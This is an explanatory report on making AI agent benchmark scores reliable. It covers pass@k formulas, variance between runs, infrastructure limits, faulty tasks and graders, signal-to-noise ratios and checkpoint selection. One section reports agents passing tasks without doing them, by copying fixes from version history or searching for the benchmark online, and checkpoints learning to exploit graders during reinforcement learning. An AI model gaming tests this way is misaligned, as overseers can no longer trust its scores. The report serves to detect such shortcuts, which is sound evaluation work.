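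To estimate these figures, a team runs each task m times, where m is at least k, and counts the successes, c. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, with C(a, b) = 0 when b is larger than a, the formulas are

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k)/C(m, k)

The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts that include at least one success. The second gives the share in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent solved a task in seven of ten attempts, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the task's pass^5 score is 21/252, or about 8%. Its pass@5 score is 100%, because only three attempts failed and every group of five therefore includes a success.

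Raising the observed success rate to the power k is simpler than using the formula, but it overestimates pass^k on average. If an agent solves a task half the time, its true pass^2 is 25%. In two runs, it has a 25% chance of succeeding twice, a 50% chance of succeeding once, and a 25% chance of failing both times. Squaring the observed success rate gives 100%, 25% and 0% in these cases, for a weighted average of 37.5%. The formula gives 100%, 0% and 0%, for the correct average of 25%.

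Bjarnason and colleagues credit the pass@k formula to Chen (2021), a paper on models that write code. They credit pass^k to τ-bench, Yao and colleagues' test of agents that use tools while interacting with a user.

Two coding agents can differ in the same way as the two refund agents. On a 500-task benchmark, agent A always solves the same 350 tasks and never solves the other 150. Agent B has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

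| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Agent B | 70% | 99.8% | 17% | 2.0 |

On difficult tasks, real agents can look more like agent B. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimization problems, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted every task three times in the Claude Code scaffold. It solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once, but solved only one of them all three times.

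### What makes scores steadier

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) examined how to reduce variation between runs when a model reasons without a full agent. It tested 12 models, along with ten strategies for using a single small model, such as taking a vote among several answers or searching through a tree of partial solutions. Each combination ran 30 times on six kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and science questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the best strategy outscored its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs, so a team that ran each strategy once would have picked the weaker one almost a quarter of the time. The best model outscored its nearest rival in 88% of paired runs.

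Most of the remedies the team tried did not make scores more stable. Scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7. Clearer prompts and more forgiving software for reading the answers raised the average score but left the spread unchanged. Settings that made models reason longer used more tokens without reliably improving accuracy or consistency.

A more accurate judge did help. The search strategies rely on a model to judge which partial solutions are worth pursuing. In a number puzzle called Game of 24, the team replaced that model with a judge that was always right, and scores rose while their spread shrank. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents a tool for checking a result against the correct solution, which improved scores on every task, whereas telling agents to check their own work had little effect. Few real jobs come with a perfect checker, but both results suggest that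 better feedback during a task improves reliability more than a lower temperature does.

Potatmitis and colleagues also found that only about 1% of the variance came from some whole runs being better than others. About a quarter remained after accounting for the benchmark, the system, the question and the number of tokens used. That remainder includes random variation in a system's answers to the same question. This variation mostly cancels out over hundreds of questions, so an overall score can look steady while many individual results change.

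### More tasks or more repeats

A team limited to 400 attempts could run 100 tasks four times each or ten tasks 40 times each. Mustahsan and colleagues approach this choice with the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 for agent A, whose result depends entirely on the task, and 0 for agent B, whose result depends entirely on chance.

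For estimating average ability, new tasks are again a better use of computing than repeats, because only more tasks reduce the error due to differences between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each give a 68% lower standard error than fewer tasks with more runs each. They assume an intraclass correlation of about 0.83, which is higher than any they measured, but the conclusion also holds for the lowest and highest values in their main experiments, 0.30 and 0.77, where the reduction would be 61% and 67%.

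Another formula in the same paper wrongly treats repeated attempts as independent and would assign the two plans the same standard error.

The measured values came from running several models 64 times per question on GAIA and FRAMES, two tests that involve looking up information. On GAIA's hardest level, accuracy rose from 6.6% for GPT-4o to 44.2% for GPT-5, and the intraclass correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.63. The variance between attempts at the same question, calculated from the reported figures, also rose, from about 0.04 to 0.09. This doesn't support Mustahsan and colleagues' reading of the higher correlation as a sign that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable. The correlation rose because GPT-5 answered some questions dependably and others hardly ever, so the differences between questions grew even faster than the variance between attempts. GPT-4o had little room to vary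 because it failed nearly every question. The variance within tasks and pass^k are better measures of whether an agent repeats its successes.

### Which variation matters for a decision

The standard error over questions estimates how much a score would vary across different sets of questions, which run-to-run variation doesn't measure. Agent A's score is the same on every run and agent B's varies, yet both have a standard error over questions of 2.0 points. Agent A still might not score 70% on 500 other tasks, because the new set might contain more of the kind it can't do.

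Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that error bars often cover only the variation between runs. The intervals for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, are an example. Similarly, the nine runs that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend can show that one agent is two points better on those 500 tasks, but not that it is two points better at repairing software in general. Every checkpoint on a training curve also answers the same questions, so even a smooth rise may reflect a lucky choice of questions.

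A company checking for regressions on a fixed list of tasks can make the error as small as it likes by repeating the test enough times. A public claim about coding ability is also subject to error from the choice of questions, and no number of repeats will remove that error.

Comparing two checkpoints falls in between, because pairing removes most of the variation due to the questions. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that the remaining variation from the questions was usually smaller than the variation from chance in the answers. In one experiment, two training runs that started from the same checkpoint were tested repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified, and the error due to the questions was about a sixth of the error due to chance in the answers. If the same ratio held for the 63% and 65% checkpoints, about eight attempts per task would be enough to detect a real two-point gain with 80% power.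 That is more computing than one attempt at each of 3,100 tasks, but the team wouldn't have to write any new tasks. Averaging the results of neighboring checkpoints takes less computing. Averaging five in a row raised the ratio of the measured gap to its standard error from 1.7 to 3.5.

To see which case it is in, a team needs the result of every attempt at every task. A few total scores give only a rough idea. The six SWE-agent runs had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but about 1.4 points would be typical given the agent's pass@1 and pass@2, so the six totals probably landed close together by luck. Wang simulated a 100-question test with five runs and found that an estimate based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual answers.

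Repeating a test also doesn't measure the effect of chance in training. Training the same model again on the same data with a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices) gives a different checkpoint. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed. On one test of factual questions, significant differences turned up more often than chance in the test would explain, and on a test of common sense they turned up less often. Even if eight attempts per task proved that the 65% checkpoint was better, the team would have to repeat the training to know whether the new data made it better.

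## When the test setup moves the score

Repeating a test averages out luck, but every repeat uses the same prompt, limits, machines and grader. An error in any of them pushes the score in the same direction each time.

Testing both checkpoints in the same setup removes such an error from the comparison only if the error affects both equally. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case where the effect was unequal. Anthropic's Buleandra had measured a substantial improvement in a newer model and was about to report it. The transcripts showed that the newer model habitually limited the number of rows in its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the improvement disappeared after Buleandra fixed the defect.

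### Prompts, limits and scaffolds

Wording alone can change which tasks an agent gets right. Rabanser and colleagues gave 15 models five paraphrases of every task. Some models were much more sensitive to the rewording than others, although most handled failing tools and changed data formats well. A team that writes its prompt for one model may therefore put the others at a disadvantage.

*SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the many choices the group makes in running that benchmark. The prompt tells the model not to modify the tests, because a model that renames a function during an otherwise sound repair would fail the project's own tests. After every turn, the scaffold tells the model how many tokens it has left. An attempt ends after 2 million newly processed tokens or 20 million tokens reread from a cache, but Epoch AI has seen models reach these limits only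 in unusual cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. In February 2026 it upgraded the scaffold, the environments and the token limits together. Scores rose significantly, so it retested key models and removed older results from its default chart.

The scaffold can matter more than the difference between two generations of a model. Brand and Denain (2025) give three examples in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* Claude 3.7 rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. GPT-4o scored 23% in SWE-agent and 33.2% in another scaffold, Agentless. DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% in Brand and Denain's tests, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. Some models often failed to call the tools in Brand and Denain's scaffold, which ended the attempt. Other scaffolds generate several solutions and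 submit the best one, so their scores aren't comparable with those from a single attempt.

A tester would ideally run every model in every scaffold to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, but this is expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking that Kapoor and Stroebl introduced in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), was meant to make such comparisons fairer by running all agents in one harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzes 29,923 HAL attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, but so many combinations are missing that it can only partly separate the two effects.

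A team comparing its own checkpoints can keep the scaffold fixed, but a poor scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is. The HAL team tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce scientific results. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then showed the team that the same model did far better in the Claude Code scaffold, especially after a few grading errors were corrected. The team checked this and announced the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

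### Memory and processor limits

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its computing cluster. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's software guaranteed that amount to each container, the isolated environment in which the agent works, but shut the container down as soon as it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end a good attempt. The official leaderboard used a service that tolerated such spikes.

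Anthropic ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from the recommended amounts to no limit, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one, a gap too large to put down to chance.

Raising the limits to about three times the recommended amounts cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks. The score rose by less than 2 points, which was within the range of chance, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits entirely cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, because the extra memory let agents solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

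One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models first install the standard data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit they crash before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs little memory. Both approaches are reasonable, but the limit determines which works. If the new training data made the 65% checkpoint more inclined to install large packages, its lead over the 63% checkpoint could grow on one cluster and vanish on another.

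The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic reports no significance test for this gap, but it is close to the two-point difference between the checkpoints.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit for each task, chosen so that scores at the two differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amounts meets this condition. Anthropic also advises being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are known to match. Its staff have noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when servers are busy, but they haven't measured this.

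A different environment can break even a benchmark's own solutions. In tests for *Veritas* (2026), the reference solutions for Terminal-Bench 4.0 failed on 22 of 66 tasks, and another ten tasks ended without a verdict. A team that hadn't tried the reference solutions first would have counted all 32 tasks against the agent.

### Faulty tasks

Some tasks penalize an agent for doing the right thing. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checked the tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, against the written policies agents must follow. In one airline task, a customer complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the flight. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate. Other tasks were ambiguous. In one, the customer wanted to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file,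 and the grader accepted only one.

Rabanser and colleagues, citing this work, count 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty and used only the other 26 in their own tests. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the errors limited airline scores to about 70%. The limit is above 52% presumably because an agent can still pass some of the faulty tasks, for instance by guessing the right card. After they corrected the answer keys and clarified the instructions, the airline scores changed as follows:

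| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. With 50 tasks and three runs, the small gaps in the original column could be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for why GPT-5 gained 34 points from the corrections and Qwen3-Thinking only 9.

Careful human review doesn't remove every fault from a benchmark. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, keeping 500 of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks after three software engineers had checked each one. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training, and many correct solutions fail the tests.

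OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool support Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that names the function differently fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

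The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, all of which were difficult for o3. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 from a review of 40 hard tasks. If no agent could legitimately solve those 82 tasks, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

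OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review using AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. The leading score was 80.3%, higher than the roughly 70% of tasks that are sound, so the model must have passed some of the broken ones through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory of the original code.

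Maintainers don't always correct faults either. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, which tests whether models can turn questions into database queries. The check found errors in 68 tasks, and 47 of those still had errors after the maintainers' own review and update.

When maintainers do correct a benchmark, old and new scores stop being comparable. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, regraded saved trajectories from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, using newer versions of the benchmark. One release had changed the criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks, which reversed 77 of 800 results, moved the models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points, and changed the order of two models. In another part of the benchmark, the regrading software failed to recognize the type of four files and recreated their environments without some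 of the tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, but the software still printed them as ordinary results.

### Graders that miss errors or never run

A coding task's tests may cover too little of the problem. In one SWE-bench task, an agent must change a curve-fitting function so that it handles missing values in either of two columns, x and y. The original test removes values from both columns in the same rows, so a coding agent from IBM passed it with code that crashes when only one column has missing values.

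In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases by having a language model write extra tests. They ran these on agents' solutions that had passed the original tests, and two of the researchers reviewed each case in which an agent's code and the human fix behaved differently. They also repaired the parser, the part of the harness that reads the test results. It had confused comments with test names and missed some tests. The new tests and the repaired parser exposed 345 wrong solutions that SWE-bench had counted as passes, 176 in SWE-bench Lite and 169 in SWE-bench Verified.

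Recalculating the December 2024 leaderboards changed the rank of 18 of 44 agents on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. At the top of the Verified list, Amazon's agent had 55.0% and an agent called devlo had 54.2%. Amazon's lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%. Small corrections were enough to change ranks because neighboring agents had similar scores. The true number of wrong passes is probably higher than 345, because the method finds only errors that its new tests trigger.

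Sometimes an agent scores zero because the grader never ran. On HAL, a general-purpose scaffold called Generalist trailed a scaffold written for τ-bench by 13 points across nine models and 41 airline tasks. Liu traced the gap to how conversations ended. The τ-bench grader runs only if the agent uses certain tools or the simulated customer signals that the conversation is over. Generalist often sent a last message and stopped before either happened, so the harness recorded a zero. The grader had run on 98% of the other scaffold's attempts but only 51% of Generalist's. When Liu graded the remaining attempts under the benchmark's own rule, Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning to the leaderboard.

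### Passing without doing the task

Much of Generalist's gain came from tasks that require no change to the airline's database, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that do require a change, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. *Veritas* counts 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, almost half of them, whose reference solution changes nothing. If a grader compared only the final databases, an agent that refused every request would pass all 24.

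An agent's score can also rise because the harness misreads test results. *VerifierBench* (2026) found false passes in 35 Terminal-Bench tasks, where the parser counted skipped tests and expected failures as successes. It also found that SWE-bench could give full credit to a report containing no tests.

Other agents look up the answer. Many coding tasks come from real projects whose later version history contains the human fix. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied fixes from that history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks network access to prevent this. Kapoor and Stroebl found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task.

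Shortcuts like these do particular damage during reinforcement learning, where a checkpoint can improve on a benchmark by getting better at exploiting its grader.

A shortcut gets the same score as honest work but leaves a different trajectory. A reader can look for commands that open the version history, searches for the benchmark's name, changes to the test files, or a pass with no relevant action before it. Kapoor and Stroebl used a language model to help search the logs of 21,730 attempts because people would have taken far too long to read them.

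Trajectories can also explain failures. The UK's AI Security Institute told agents to call a tool on every turn and found that two of them did so less than half the time. Several others often gave up, stating in about 30% of their messages that the task was unsolvable with the information provided. Better instructions or a different scaffold might have raised their scores. Anthropic describes an opposite case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a policy loophole that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

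However, the records need checking. The τ-bench grader calculates the correct result by running the reference solution in the agent's environment, and HAL saved those steps as if the agent had taken them. Liu found the grader's steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed a complete correct solution. The raw log of the model's outputs, which Liu used for comparison, doesn't have this problem.

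### What benchmark papers leave out

Readers can allow for the test setup only if they know what it was. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model were about ten points apart. The reports used different scaffolds, one of which had changed in the meantime, and it was still unclear after an afternoon of reading which score to cite.

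This led them to audit 12 well-known papers in May 2026, eight introducing agent benchmarks and four introducing older tests without agents. They scored how fully each paper described the benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older papers 0.66. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures don't support their view that the gap comes partly from the harness category, which they applied only to agent papers. Without that category, the agent average would be slightly lower, at 0.36.

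None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models, and none fully identified the software environment. Some named the environment by a label, which maintainers can later attach to different software. A digest, a code computed from the software's contents, would show whether the software had changed.

The averages are rough, because a single auditor scored every paper in one pass and worked from only the abstract and code repository for two of them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say a second auditor could reasonably change two or three of the individual scores. The audit covers papers that introduced benchmarks, so it doesn't measure what AI companies disclose when they publish results. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* shows that fuller disclosure is possible, since it documents its hardware and checks its setup by reproducing a score OpenAI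 published.

### Finding the cause of a sudden drop

Suppose the 65% checkpoint's successor scores 58% on the same 500 tasks. If their results differ about as often as the earlier pair's did, the seven-point drop is almost four standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the team has also updated the scaffold, moved to a new cluster and installed a new version of the benchmark since the last test.

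Two extra tests can separate the model from the setup. The team reruns the old checkpoint in the new setup, then the new checkpoint in the old setup. It can do this only if it has kept the old scaffold, environment, tasks and grader along with the old checkpoint. Ignoring small chance differences, the results might look like this:

| Old checkpoint, new setup | New checkpoint, old setup | Where the drop comes from |
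|---|---|---|
| 58% | 65% | The setup |
| 65% | 58% | The checkpoint |
| 61% | 62% | Partly each |
| 65% | 65% | The two in combination |

The pattern in the last row could occur if the new checkpoint installs larger packages and the new cluster has a tighter memory limit. Either change alone would be harmless. If the results fit none of these patterns, the team should also rerun the old checkpoint in the old setup. A score well below 65% there would mean something outside the saved setup has changed, such as an online service the agent uses.

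If the setup changed the score, the team can restore the old parts one at a time, starting with the grader, because it can regrade saved trajectories without running the model. It should first confirm that the old grader still gives the old scores, since regrading can go wrong, as it did in τ²-bench. Next, it can run the reference solutions and an agent that does nothing in the new environment. The reference solutions should pass, and the idle agent should fail every task that requires a change. The team needs to pay for new runs with the old prompt, scaffold or limits only after these checks.

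Whatever the reruns show, the team reads the failures, starting with tasks that the old checkpoint solved and the new one didn't. For each, it checks whether the grader ran, whether the container crashed or ran out of time, and whether the agent's answer was actually correct. Failures that these checks don't explain may be real regressions. The team should also read some of the old checkpoint's passes on those tasks. If the old checkpoint copied fixes from a version history that the new environment removes, the old score was too high and the lower one is more accurate.

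## Choosing tests that can guide a training run

A sound setup is of little use if the test can't detect the effect of a team's change. To guide a training run, a test must give better models clearly higher scores, and those scores should change smoothly between checkpoints. Its tasks must suit the model's current ability, and it must use little enough compute to be run dozens or hundreds of times.

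### Scores near 0% and 100%

Suppose new training data doubles a model's odds of solving every task in a 500-task benchmark, so that a task with one success per failure now has two. The effect on the score depends on where the model started:

| Score before | Score after | Extra tasks solved | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 83 | 5.4 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 2 or 3 | 0.9 |

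The last column treats the two scores as separate tests. The model improved equally in all three cases, but the team would notice the improvement only in the middle one. A model can score 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test by guessing, so a score that low is uninformative. The highest achievable score can also be well below 100% when some tasks are faulty, as in SWE-bench Verified.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses "stagnation" instead when the top models are indistinguishable at a low score, since better methods might separate them again. The researchers compared the top five models on each of 60 benchmarks and rated 29 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to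 be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

The count of 29 depends heavily on one assumption. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, the rating treats a benchmark with n questions as if it had √n, so 500 questions count as about 22. If the top scores on such a benchmark were around 80%, a 7-point spread among the five best models would count as high saturation, even though it is almost three standard errors when all 500 questions are counted. Replacing this assumption with either of two others about size moved more than three-quarters of the benchmarks into a different category, but left their order much the same.

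A team can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, or measure the length of tasks an agent can complete (covered in a later section).

### Signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, worked out how to calculate whether a benchmark is useful during development. They define two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score)/mean score, across different models trained with similar amounts of computing

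noise = standard deviation/mean score, across the last few checkpoints of one training run

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. For models with 300 million weights, the two tests had nearly the same signal (0.056 and 0.054), but the noise was 0.010 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU, so the ratios were about 6 and 14. A given gap between two models is therefore less likely to be noise on MMLU.

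To see whether the ratio matters in practice, the team looked at ablations in which developers train a small model on each candidate dataset, then train the large model on the one that scores best. Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs that rank in the same order for the small and large models. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, and guessing would get about half of them right.

The small models had 60 million to 750 million weights and the large ones about 1 billion. The ratio of signal to noise predicted a benchmark's decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise did so alone. ARC Easy, a school science test, had a ratio of 21, and models with 150 million weights ranked 93% of pairs correctly on it. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a ratio of 1.2 and a decision accuracy of 46%, which is no better than chance.

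Developers also extrapolate from a series of small models to the score of a large one. Heineman and colleagues did this in two steps. They first predicted the model's loss L on the correct answers from its number of weights N and training tokens D, then converted the loss into a score:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

score = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The remaining letters are constants fitted to the small models. The prediction error is the gap between the predicted and actual scores, divided by the actual score. For a model with 13 billion weights, it was 0.4% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and 11.6% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Across 30 benchmarks, the error tended to be larger where the big model's score varied more between checkpoints (a correlation of 0.65). When a score moves by 2% from one checkpoint to the next, a prediction within 1% of it is partly luck.

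The full study covered 465 models with up to 32 billion weights. The most useful benchmarks changed with the size of the model, as these signal-to-noise ratios show:

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Minerva MATH (competition problems) | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |
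| MBPP | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

A team that chose its tests using small models and kept them for a larger run would have dropped Minerva MATH too early and would be relying on SocialIQA just as it stopped being useful.

The ratios in this table probably make the benchmarks look better than they are. At these sizes, the signal came from at least eight models by various developers, and these models differ far more than two versions of one recipe do. The signal also depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so one unusually weak model can inflate it.

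### Improving a weak test

The remedy with the largest effect was to stop scoring answers as simply right or wrong. Heineman and colleagues instead measured the probability a model gives to the correct answer, in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer)/length of the answer in bytes

Lower is better. Suppose training raises the probability of a ten-byte answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. The model will still almost never produce that answer, so its accuracy stays at zero, but its bits per byte fall from 2.0 to 1.0. The new measure helped most on mathematics and programming, where small models solve almost nothing:

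| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of benchmarks, and the error in scaling predictions fell on 73%. But decision accuracy as defined here uses the same measure for small and large models. The 90% decision accuracy on Minerva MATH therefore means that the ranking by bits per byte carries over to larger models. It doesn't show that the ranking predicts which large model will solve more problems. Bits per byte also needs a reference answer, so it suits base models better than agents, which can repair the same bug in many ways.

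Another remedy is to drop the noisiest parts of a benchmark. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios had a better ratio together than all 57 subjects, and using only those 16 raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. It also reduced the scaling error by 32%, according to Heineman and colleagues. On AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a language model, using six subtasks instead of the full set raised decision accuracy by 5 points. A team that tries this should confirm the gain on models it didn't use to pick the subtasks, and check that the remaining subtasks still cover what it wants to measure.

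A low ratio might also be a sign of faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. This is only weak evidence, since about seven would be expected by chance.

Adding questions helped a lot up to about 1,000 questions, but beyond that the gains shrank on some benchmarks. AutoBencher had the most noise between checkpoints despite having more than 30,000 questions. A larger set reduces the random error from which questions happen to be included, but not the noise that arises when a model's answers to a whole type of question change during training.

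The third remedy is to average the scores of the last few checkpoints, which requires only extra tests. Averaging five checkpoints for both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy on the combined 30-benchmark score from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most individual benchmarks, accuracy changed by less than a point, and on a few it fell. Averaging the small models' scores also made scaling predictions more accurate on 20 of the 30 benchmarks, and cut the error on GSM8K from 7.5 points to 3.9. In the middle of training, a running average also helped predict which of two models would end up ahead. While scores are still rising, though, the average of the last five checkpoints describes the model as it was about two checkpoints ago.

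### Picking the best checkpoint

A training run often produces many checkpoints, and the highest score among them tends to overstate that checkpoint's ability. Suppose 20 equally good checkpoints are each tested once, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the typical figure for the coding agents in an earlier section. The best score will be about 2.8 points above the checkpoints' true ability, and there is an 85% chance that at least one checkpoint will score two or more points too high.

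For k equally good checkpoints with standard deviation σ, the expected excess of the best score is

excess = σ × k∫zφ(z)Φ(z)^(k−1)dz

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. With σ at 1.5 points, this gives:

| Checkpoints compared | Expected excess of the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.8 |
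| 100 | 3.8 |

The solution is to test the chosen checkpoint again and report only the new result. The luck that gave it the highest score doesn't carry over to the second test, so in this example the new score will on average show no advantage.

Real checkpoints usually differ somewhat in true score, and when they do, choosing the highest scorer helps. If the true scores of the 20 checkpoints also had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest scorer would measure about 4 points above average, and about half of that lead would be real. In general, the real share of the lead is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the measured scores.

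The chosen checkpoint may still happen to suit those particular tasks, so a public claim needs results on tasks that weren't used to choose it. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve other language models, reports results on a set of "generalization" benchmarks for both the final checkpoint and the one with the best proxy score. When Claude Code ran the training, the chosen checkpoints averaged 1.4 to 3.2 points higher than the final ones in all five subjects, though over only three training runs. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents to do machine-learning work, avoids the problem by reporting results for the final checkpoint of every run.

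### Training the same model twice

Even a fresh test measures only one checkpoint. Whether the new training data would help again depends on how much scores vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets things like the starting weights and data order.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe spending weeks comparing ways to make a model with 35 billion weights reason in Greek. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the small set of extra weights they were training. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same questions at temperature zero. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

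The weak run did badly on logic questions, partly because it failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other runs. The median length of the models' reasoning barely changed, ranging from 132 to 152 words. A test can therefore be too noisy for one question about a training run but precise enough for another.

The standard deviation of the three scores was 4.4 points. The formula used earlier for the number of tasks also gives the number of training runs if v is replaced with twice the variance between runs. For 90% power, a team needs about 11 runs of each recipe to detect a 6.3-point effect and 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect. Showing that new data accounted for the two-point difference between the 63% and 65% checkpoints would take about 100 runs of each recipe, or six if the standard deviation were 1 point.

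Other training runs have been much steadier. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on programming problems, and *MLToolBench* and *ParetoRSI-Gym* also repeated their training. All four papers used three runs per setting:

| Source | Training | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Fine-tuning for Greek, 35 billion weights | 4.4 |
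| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | Training directed by AI agents, 4 billion weights | Mostly 1 to 3, at most 6.9 |
| *MLToolBench* | Reinforcement learning for an agent, 35 billion weights | 0.6 to 1.0 |
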